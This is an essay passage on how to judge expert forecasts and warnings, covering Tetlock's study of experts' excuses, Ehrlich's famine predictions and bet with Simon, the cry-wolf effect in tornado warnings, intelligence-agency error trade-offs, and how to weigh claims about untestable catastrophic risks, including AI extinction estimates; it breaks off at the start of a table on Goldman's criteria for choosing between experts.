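Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examined how experts defended themselves when events went against them. A common defence was that the event had nearly happened. Someone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% voted for sovereignty. Other experts said that the event was still coming, or that they had made the right mistake, since a false alarm is better than a missed danger.

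Tetlock tested these defences by adjusting the scores in several ways to allow for the hedgehogs' excuses, and the foxes stayed ahead every time. The defence that history would prove the hedgehogs right in the long run could hold for only a few of them, because they held opposing ideologies and so could not all be right about where history was going.

He was most suspicious of how selectively experts used the defences. They asked for leniency when their own predictions had almost come true, but hardly any extended it to opponents who had come just as close. A near miss is a fair defence if the expert would accept it from a rival and admit that some of her own successes nearly failed. "The condition didn't hold" is fair if the original forecast included the condition. "Better safe than sorry" can justify the advice to take precautions, but not the number in the forecast.

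### Paul Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes anyone began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions changed the date to the 1970s and 1980s.

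This forecast is much easier to score than "a serious possibility" because it names an event and a time frame, and its "will" implies a probability close to 100%. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed several million people in those two decades, but not hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell by about a quarter between 1968 and 1990. At 100%, the famine forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Someone who had put the risk at 30% would have scored 0.09.

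There were good reasons for a warning in 1968. India's monsoon had failed in both 1965 and 1966, the country depended on American grain, and other writers also expected mass starvation. But Indian farmers were already planting new high-yielding wheat, and in 1968 they harvested about a third more than in any previous year. The evidence justified serious concern about famine, but not the claim that no programme could prevent one.

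Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defended it in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009). They argued that it had made people think about real problems, and that critics had mistaken its scenarios for predictions. They admitted that the scenarios had been "way off, especially in their timing", but the book had said that none of them would come true as stated. This is a good defence of the scenarios, but not of the opening lines, which were plain predictions. Ehrlich also couldn't say that people had heeded his warning in time, because he had ruled that out in advance. The Ehrlichs also thought that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future, which is a new warning and needs its own time horizon.

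### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper. In 1980 he offered to bet critics that the inflation-adjusted price of any raw materials they chose would fall by any date they chose more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. On paper they bought $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 bundle cost more in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

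The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon had some luck with the decade. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and in 1985 the cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski replayed the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of them. Those periods overlap, and a century contains only ten separate decades, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The result also depends on how prices are measured. In *Luck or Insight?* (2020), Pooley and Tupy counted how many hours people had to work to buy the metals, and found that Simon would have won most of the time. Wages rose over the century, so a metal's price could rise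 while the hours of work needed to buy it fell.

Ehrlich told a reporter in 1990 that his bet with Simon didn't mean anything. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well so far as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich was right that the price of tungsten is weak evidence about famine or the climate. But he had chosen the metals and the date, and would hardly have called the bet meaningless if he had won.

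In 1995 Simon offered to bet again, this time on any trend in human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider proposed fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because these trends measured the state of the environment rather than human welfare. Each side wanted to bet on what its own theory predicted best. The earlier bet on metals was a clear test, but of a question only loosely connected to the one they were arguing about.

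### Which errors matter most

A score treats all errors of the same size alike. But in *‘Everyone gets it wrong sometimes’ is a bad argument*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues that a fair judge should also consider how easily the expert could have avoided the error, how often she makes such errors, and how much harm they could do.

His example of an avoidable error is the claim that COVID-19 killed only 1 in 10,000 people it infected in countries such as Britain. More than 50,000 people in Britain died of it in 2020, so the claim would require over 500 million infections, several times the country's population. By contrast, people who said in early 2021 that vaccines substantially reduced transmission were right about the variants then circulating. Omicron, which spread far more easily among vaccinated people, appeared only late that year.

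On frequency, he points out that five wrong claims in a hundred papers make a better record than five in five. On harm, he multiplies the probability that a claim is wrong by the damage it would do if it were. Ehrlich scores badly on harm because he endorsed a proposal to stop sending food to countries that were supposedly beyond saving, and the people who proposed it counted India among them. A government that acted on his false prediction by withholding food could have caused a famine.

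Kucharski also suggests that judges should penalise overconfidence more than excessive caution. He notes that medical researchers typically accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one, so they treat the first error as four times as serious. That ratio suits assertions of knowledge, including the confident claim in mid-2020 that there would be no second wave of COVID-19. It would be a poor guide to whether someone should have issued a warning, because missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

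Experts who expect people to count only their mistakes can protect themselves by saying little and being vague. Kucharski would therefore also credit experts for being right. He prefers 99 correct and useful statements plus one ambiguous one to 100 ambiguous and useless ones.

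## How far should a false alarm lower trust in the next warning?

Few people who hear a warning know the expert's full record. Many remember only her last warning, and if it was a false alarm, they may ignore the next one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's shepherd boy, who shouted "Wolf!" for fun until nobody came when a real wolf did. The villagers had good reason to distrust the boy because he was lying. A forecaster whose storm turns away at the last moment has given people much less reason to distrust her, but they may still stop listening.

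### Do people stop listening?

Carnation, a small town in Washington state, lies below a dam, and its evacuation alarm has sounded several times by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in the laboratory and described his results in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again, and the second threat frightened them less. However, fearing a shock in a laboratory is very different from deciding to leave home, and most of the later evidence comes from American tornado warnings.

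About three-quarters of those tornado warnings are false alarms, which is close to Sergeant Finley's share in 1884, though modern warnings cover much smaller areas and shorter periods. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not know who had taken shelter.

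Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), within a few weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted on the latest warning. By the study's estimates, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of false alarms cut the odds of doing anything at all by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

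The residents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most of the areas over half the warnings had been false. Their impressions also did not predict what they did. A rate that people hadn't noticed seems unlikely to have changed their behaviour so much, so something else about the counties may have done so. The 804 people lived in 17 counties, from the Bronx to rural Mississippi, so the study compares only 17 local false-alarm rates, and such places differ in many other ways. Only 11% of the households responded, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge "significant caution".

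In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought the National Weather Service made more errors trusted it less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. But distrust may also lead people to remember more errors, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they have done.

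Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concluded in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that, by contrast, fears that false alarms make the public complacent may be overblown. They too found no correlation between the share of warnings people thought were false alarms and the actual share in their county. Most of the older studies of hurricanes and floods that Trainor and colleagues review found no cry-wolf effect either.

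These studies conflict partly because they measure different things, such as deaths, remembered actions and intentions, and partly because researchers can't assign false alarms to counties at random, as they can to people in a laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, giving some groups more false alarms than others. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part and the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate.

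Reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference, and groups that received very few or very many made worse decisions. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of frost. People given a probability can see in advance that some warnings will be false alarms.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards may also help. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond as well to the next warning. Many people already distinguish a warning that proved false from one that was unjustified. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. A few of the second group thought the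 forecasters had lied.

### How people rate a probability

A stated probability protects a forecaster only if people take it into account when they judge her. Naborn (2024) asked 164 people to compare two imaginary pundits. One predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by only 4, but people preferred the first, who had named the winner.

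In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark described to 291 people a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Some read that she gave this a 20% likelihood, some that she called it "unlikely", and others read both. The lava then went further. She lost credibility with every group, least with the people who had read only the number and most with those who had read only the word.

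In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) told 258 people about a financial adviser who said that a share had about a 20% or a 70% chance of rising substantially, or that a rise was "unlikely" or "likely". Participants imagined investing if the forecast was high and staying out if it was low, and then learned what the share had done. Advisers on the right side of 50% received an average credibility rating of 6.97, and those on the wrong side 3.92. When a predicted rise did not happen, advisers who had said 70% were rated no more credible than those who had said "likely". Yet an adviser whose 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will be on the wrong side three times in ten.

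An expert who warns of a disaster usually expects it not to happen, but people may not give her credit for this. In one study, when a share failed to rise, participants gave less credit to an adviser who had put the chance of a rise at "20%" than to one who had called a rise "unlikely". Collins and Mandel think "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening and sounds like advice against buying, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to it happening. If people judge warnings about dams in the same way, an engineer who warns of a 10% chance of failure will seem wrong when the dam stands.

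In a second experiment, with 601 people, Collins and Mandel found that credibility hardly depended on how far the forecast was from the outcome, once they controlled for whether the advice people inferred from the forecast had turned out well. They recommend that experts give the forecast as a number and argue for their advice separately. The engineer who says "5%, and I would repair it at anything above 2%" keeps the two separate in this way.

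### What a false alarm is evidence about

How far people *should* lower their trust depends on how much they learn from the false alarm. If 26 of the last 100 tornado warnings were followed by a tornado, one more false alarm makes it 26 out of 101. The chance that the next warning is right falls from 26% to 25.7%, which is too small a drop to justify ignoring it. A single quiet period after a 10% warning about a dam is almost as uninformative, as the owner choosing between two engineers found.

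A false alarm tells people more when somebody has checked the claim behind it. Suppose an engineer uses software to interpret radar scans of the ground. She reports a leak under a dam, and drilling finds dry, solid rock. Beforehand, the owner thought there was a 10% chance that she was careless, a 10% chance that the software was flawed, and an 80% chance that neither was true. (To keep the sums short, he ignores the possibility of both.) Either fault would make 60% of reported leaks false, compared with 5% if there is no fault. The chance of each explanation producing a false report is:

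Careless engineer: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Flawed software: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Neither: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

These add up to 0.16, so the chance that she is careless is now 0.06 ÷ 0.16, or about 38%. The chance that the software is flawed is also about 38%. How much this should affect trust in the next report of a leak depends on where that report comes from.

| Who reports the next leak | Chance it is false, before the drilling | After the drilling |
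|---|---|---|
| The same engineer with the same software | 16% | 46% |
| The same engineer with a different, reliable method | 11% | 26% |
| Another engineer, known to be careful, with the same software | 11% | 26% |
| The careful engineer with the reliable method | 5% | 5% |

Distrust should therefore carry over to another expert only as far as she relies on the same data, model or assumptions. A second false alarm can also shift distrust from the first expert to a tool that both experts used. If the careful engineer uses the same software on a second dam and also reports a leak that isn't there, the chance that the software is flawed rises to 88%. The chance that the first engineer was careless falls to 7%, which is lower than it was before anyone drilled.

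The false alarms in Carnation showed that the alarm system was unreliable, but not that the dam was safer. When Curveball proved to be a fabricator, every estimate of Iraq's mobile biological factories that relied on him lost its support. His lies did not directly discredit the suspicion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which rested on other evidence, such as the aluminium tubes. But that suspicion was also wrong, and the two errors had a common cause, because analysts assumed Iraq was hiding weapons when they interpreted both sets of evidence. Arguments that look separate may share an assumption, and people should check for one before treating the arguments as independent.

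Ehrlich's warning of famine and Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer are a clearer case of separate arguments. Ehrlich's mistake was no reason to doubt Molina and Rowland, because their warning depended on the chemistry of chlorine, not on harvests or population growth. His mistake did justify discounting his own confidence when he turned to other subjects, but not any temperature measurements he might cite from someone else.

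People sometimes distrust a whole class of warnings, such as predictions of environmental disaster. This is reasonable if they know how often such warnings come true, which they can't learn from a list of famous failures. Even when the base rate is low, good evidence about a particular hazard can outweigh it. Anyone who dismisses warnings about AI because Ehrlich was wrong needs to name an error common to both sets of warnings.

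### Punishing one mistake encourages the other

Forecasters also react to complaints about false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American meteorologists have tried since 2011 to raise fewer false alarms, even at the risk of missing some storms and warning of others later. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affect casualties about equally, so accepting shorter notice to reduce false alarms may not save lives.

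Intelligence agencies have also swung between warning too little and warning too much. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the American agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for inferring too much from the evidence about Iraq. An agency that has just missed a threat begins to warn on weaker evidence. The resulting false alarms give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it demands stronger evidence until it misses another threat. The American errors about Iraq in 1991 and 2002 fit this pattern.

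Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the problem using the example of analysts who must decide which authoritarian regimes are unstable. Some stable regimes look shaky, and some unstable ones look stable. Suppose there are 100 regimes of each kind, and the average unstable regime scores one standard deviation higher on an index of warning signs than the average stable one.

| The analysts' policy | Correct warnings | Misses | False alarms |
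|---|---|---|---|
| Warn on weak evidence | 84 | 16 | 50 |
| Demand strong evidence | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| Use a better index, with a gap of two standard deviations | 84 | 16 | 16 |

If the analysts change how much evidence they demand, they exchange 34 misses for 34 false alarms and still make 66 mistakes. Only a better index reduces the total. Tetlock and Mellers fear that blame hinders such improvements, because it encourages agencies to defend old judgements and write forecasts that nobody can prove wrong. In an example they invented, a forecast says that the North Korean regime will "quite likely" continue as before but might change sharply in either direction, so the forecaster could claim to have been right whatever happened. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), summarising another chapter by the same two psychologists, notes that agencies also tend to hold analysts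 responsible more for following procedures than for being accurate.

Their remedy has three steps. First, politicians of both parties would agree that judging agencies by their latest failure is making the problem worse. Second, analysts would give numerical probabilities, and the agencies would score them over many forecasts and use the scores to learn which training and methods work. Politicians would decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and analysts would not inflate a probability to make sure someone listened. Third, the agencies would invite their critics to join in what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds. For example, analysts who are 90% confident that China's aims are defensive might agree to drop to 75% if its navy became more aggressive than they expected.

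Tetlock and Mellers admit that scoring intelligence agencies' forecasts might not work. The first agency to publish its scores could look bad beside prediction markets, and its critics might use the admitted mistakes against it. Some politicians find it convenient to blame intelligence agencies. Few would say in public how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one radioactive bomb in an American city, and a politician who says that no miss is tolerable is asking for unlimited false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers also say that nobody knows how much more accurate the forecasts could become. But the Canadian study showed that scoring them is feasible.

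The choice of score would matter most for rare disasters. Tetlock and Mellers want the basic score to treat overestimates and underestimates alike, which removes the reward for exaggerating. But the Brier score gives nearly the same result for a forecast of 5% as for one of 0%, so if an agency rewarded its analysts on that score alone, they would have little reason to warn of a 5% risk. Tetlock and Mellers would therefore let politicians choose additional scores that give more weight to whichever error they fear more.

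## How should expert claims about a risk that cannot be tested be weighed?

An intelligence agency can score its forecasts because coups, elections and invasions keep happening. Forecasts of some other harms cannot be scored this way. A harm may be very rare, like the impact of an asteroid large enough to end civilisation, or new, like the escape of a virus that nobody has made before. It may be irreversible, so people cannot let it happen once and learn from it. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the warning was right. People still have to decide what to do about such risks, so they have to judge the arguments and the experts without waiting for the outcome.

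### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the physicists' argument is sound. The chance that they have made a serious mistake is probably much greater than one in a billion. The whole risk therefore has two parts:

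(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001

The total risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake, so it would hardly change if they refined their calculation and got one in a trillion. To reduce the total, they would have to make a mistake less likely or show that the experiment would probably be safe even if they had made one.

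A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give a drug, even though lives depend on it.

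An expert's mistake may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

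Extra uncertainty could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them, but it tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the rule does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

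### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before the European laboratory CERN switched it on, critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have caused even more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

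Ord and colleagues examined a similar argument about an earlier American collider. Physicists had argued, in about 30 steps, that the risk of a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' upper limit for the risk.

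Five years after the American collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival gives a false sense of security, because nobody could find themselves on a planet that had already been destroyed. They used the date when the Earth formed to calculate a new limit on the risk from colliders, which they put below one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* soon identified a mistake in this calculation. It works only if a catastrophe prevents planets from forming as effectively as it destroys them, which need not be true of an event that destroys one planet at a time.

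CERN's argument about black holes was stronger because it had three parts, each of which would still help if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will last anyway, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

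CERN's physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, told a conference the probability was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ (a 1 followed by 40 zeros). No human argument is reliable enough to justify an estimate of total risk that low.

Ord and colleagues illustrated how low the risk would need to be. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this was too bold to assume without further argument, and asked for more analysis.

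This is the weakest part of their case. A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason to think a machine is safe, but it isn't evidence that the machine is dangerous. Each of the feared disasters also requires several speculative ideas to be true, so a figure below 0.15% doesn't seem so bold. The collider has since run for years without causing a disaster, which counts against a high yearly risk but doesn't show whether that risk is closer to one in 10 million or one in a billion.

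### The same rule for alarms

Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument should lower a very high estimate, just as they raise a very low one. Suppose an expert argues that a new technology has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A listener thinks her argument is 20% likely to be sound, and without it he would put the risk at 1%. His estimate should be

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108

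or about 11%. He can think that she is probably wrong and still have good reason to worry.

| Chance that her argument is sound | Total risk if the background risk is 1% | Total risk if the background risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.06% |

When the argument has a fair chance of being sound, the background risk hardly matters, so people may be tempted to defend a weak argument by saying that it deserves at least *some* weight. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and criticises it. The criticism is fair when nobody gives reasons for the weight. An argument with five independent steps, each 70% likely to be right, has about a 17% chance of being sound, but a critic who has found a serious gap in one step may reasonably put the chance at 1%.

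A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a precaution against a very unlikely disaster by claiming that it would be enormous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if those claims deserve a reasonable amount of weight, so the listener still has to examine the arguments behind them.

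### Indirect tests

Experts who can't test a whole claim can often test parts of it. Suppose biologists warn that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. They can study how often laboratory workers infect themselves, whether the virus spreads between animals and whether existing vaccines stop it. If one necessary step is ten times less likely than they assumed, their estimate for that route should fall tenfold. But they may have overlooked another route to the same disaster. People can also make almost any risk look small by splitting it into enough steps, since seven steps at 50% each multiply to less than 1%.

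Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the theory behind a risk estimate also gives the right frequency for smaller, more common disasters of the same kind. This works well for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the same physics governs both, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The check works less well where the large harm might come about differently. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that AI has so far caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that these deaths would in any case be evidence about today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

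Near misses are hard to interpret. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The incident showed that such errors could happen, but also that a person could catch one. Suppose historians find 20 such near misses. The chance of avoiding war in all 20 was about 12% if each had a 10% chance of starting one, and about 82% if each had a 1% chance. A long list of near misses therefore shows that dangerous situations are common, but it also suggests that each one was less dangerous than it looked.

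People also dispute base rates, because they disagree about which cases are comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. People have compared human extinction caused by AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can at least choose several classes of cases before calculating the rates, and publish all the results. If the rates run from 0.1% to 5%, she has a range to start from, but she can't present either end as *the* base rate.

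Estimates should also be consistent with one another. Nobody should give human extinction a higher probability than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or think extinction more likely by 2050 than by 2100. Estimates also shouldn't depend much on how the question is asked. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, when the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. We can learn almost nothing about the risk from answers that unstable.

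Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose two tests that any reliable estimator should pass. It should do well on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should respond to relevant evidence. They applied these tests to panels of AI language models acting as experts. On three sets of hacking tasks, two leading models predicted other AI systems' success rates with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and tasks, the predictions became little better than noise, as expected if the models had been relying on that information.

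Lorenz and Fritz also compared such panels with human experts, this time letting the models read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The models and the humans agreed on most questions about cybersecurity and rising seas. They differed most on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. One large gap arose because the question was ambiguous and the two sides answered different versions of it. People can give human experts the same two tests. Someone whose estimate stays the same whatever evidence she hears fails the second. However, passing both on hacking tasks doesn't prove that anyone can predict an unprecedented disaster.

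### Is survival evidence of safety?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that humanity's survival so far, which people often cite when they doubt a warning of extinction, is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, 1,000 planets might each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during a certain period, and intelligent life might survive such an eruption only 10% of the time. About 500 planets would have no eruption, and intelligent life would survive on about 50 of the other 500. Observers would find traces of an eruption on only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9%, even though the true chance was 50%.

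If eruptions always killed everyone, no observer would find traces of one, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues call this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. They think it leads scientists who rely on the Earth's record to underestimate dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists can partly avoid the problem by using other evidence, such as searches of the sky for asteroids.

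The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and that this evidence cancels the bias. A second group of 1,000 planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10%, helps show why.

| | Planets with a 50% chance | Planets with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 10 |
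| Eruption, life ends | 450 | 90 |

Suppose an observer doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on and finds no trace of an eruption. Of the 1,400 planets like that, 900 are the safer kind, so she should be 64% confident that hers is one of them. She would reach the same figure if eruptions never killed anybody, because the number of such planets would be the same.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can say that an observer should take her own existence for granted and compare only the planets where life survived. Among those, 91% of the more dangerous kind (500 out of 550) and 99% of the safer kind (900 out of 910) have a quiet past. Finding that her own planet had a quiet past would therefore raise her confidence that it is the safer kind only from 50% to 52%.

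The dispute is about whether someone may treat the survival of life on her own planet as evidence that fatal disasters are rare there. Thomas argues that she may, using the example of Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly learn from the Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare there. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about its history, so it would be odd if he had to draw a different conclusion. Thomas's view seems better, though it depends on disputed ideas about how people should reason from their own existence. A reader's comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* adds that scientists know of few or no near misses for total extinction. If such disasters were common, we would expect to find traces of some that almost killed everyone.

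If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom were wrong to think the collider's safety argument needed their correction, and Ord and colleagues lose their best example of a flaw that experts had missed. But specialists have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether the argument was flawed, and that disagreement is itself a reason to allow for error.

Even without an anthropic shadow, a short period of survival is only weak evidence that a risk is low. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 77 years would be 46%, and if the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 93%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one.

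Humanity's much longer history is more reassuring about natural dangers. Our species has existed for 200,000 years, and in a calculation Thomas discusses, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. However, that survival is not evidence about the risk from a technology invented last year.

### The case against extinction probabilities

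Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable for governments to use. They say a forecaster can justify a probability only with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement. Human extinction has no past frequency, and nobody has a theory of AI and society as dependable as the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. This leaves only personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

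A good track record may not show how much weight an expert's claim about an untestable risk deserves, because success at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. A record may also fail to reveal exaggerated estimates of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. By one calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

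Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one in a hundred of those questions concerns an event less likely than 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such unlikely events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score, so exaggeration about rare events can be detected in principle. But nobody can collect a thousand risks comparable to human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction risk.

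They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may well expect it to be dangerous. People who already fear AI may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. They mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but don't discuss them. In their view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, and a democratic government should be able to explain a restriction to those who lose out. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

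The first reader to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that, if nobody knows the risk, the two can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that governments should also ask which policies would help if the risk is high. The burden of proof is also disputable, because developing a dangerous technology can harm people who never agreed to it, and they too may ask for a justification.

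*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies more generally that decision-makers have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers who feared a launch in cold weather had no large trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the risk were below the precaution's action threshold, even if it refuses to give a number.

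Governments don't need to ask every expert for a percentage. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability. One simple way is to ask which decision would be best under each of several plausible accounts of the danger. If the same precaution is best under all of them, the government doesn't have to decide which expert is right.

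### Choosing between experts

Sometimes the decision does depend on which expert is right, and a layperson can't check their technical claims. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use instead. Each has a weakness, and some of these weaknesses are worse when nobody can test the risk.

| Evidence | Weakness |
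|---|---|
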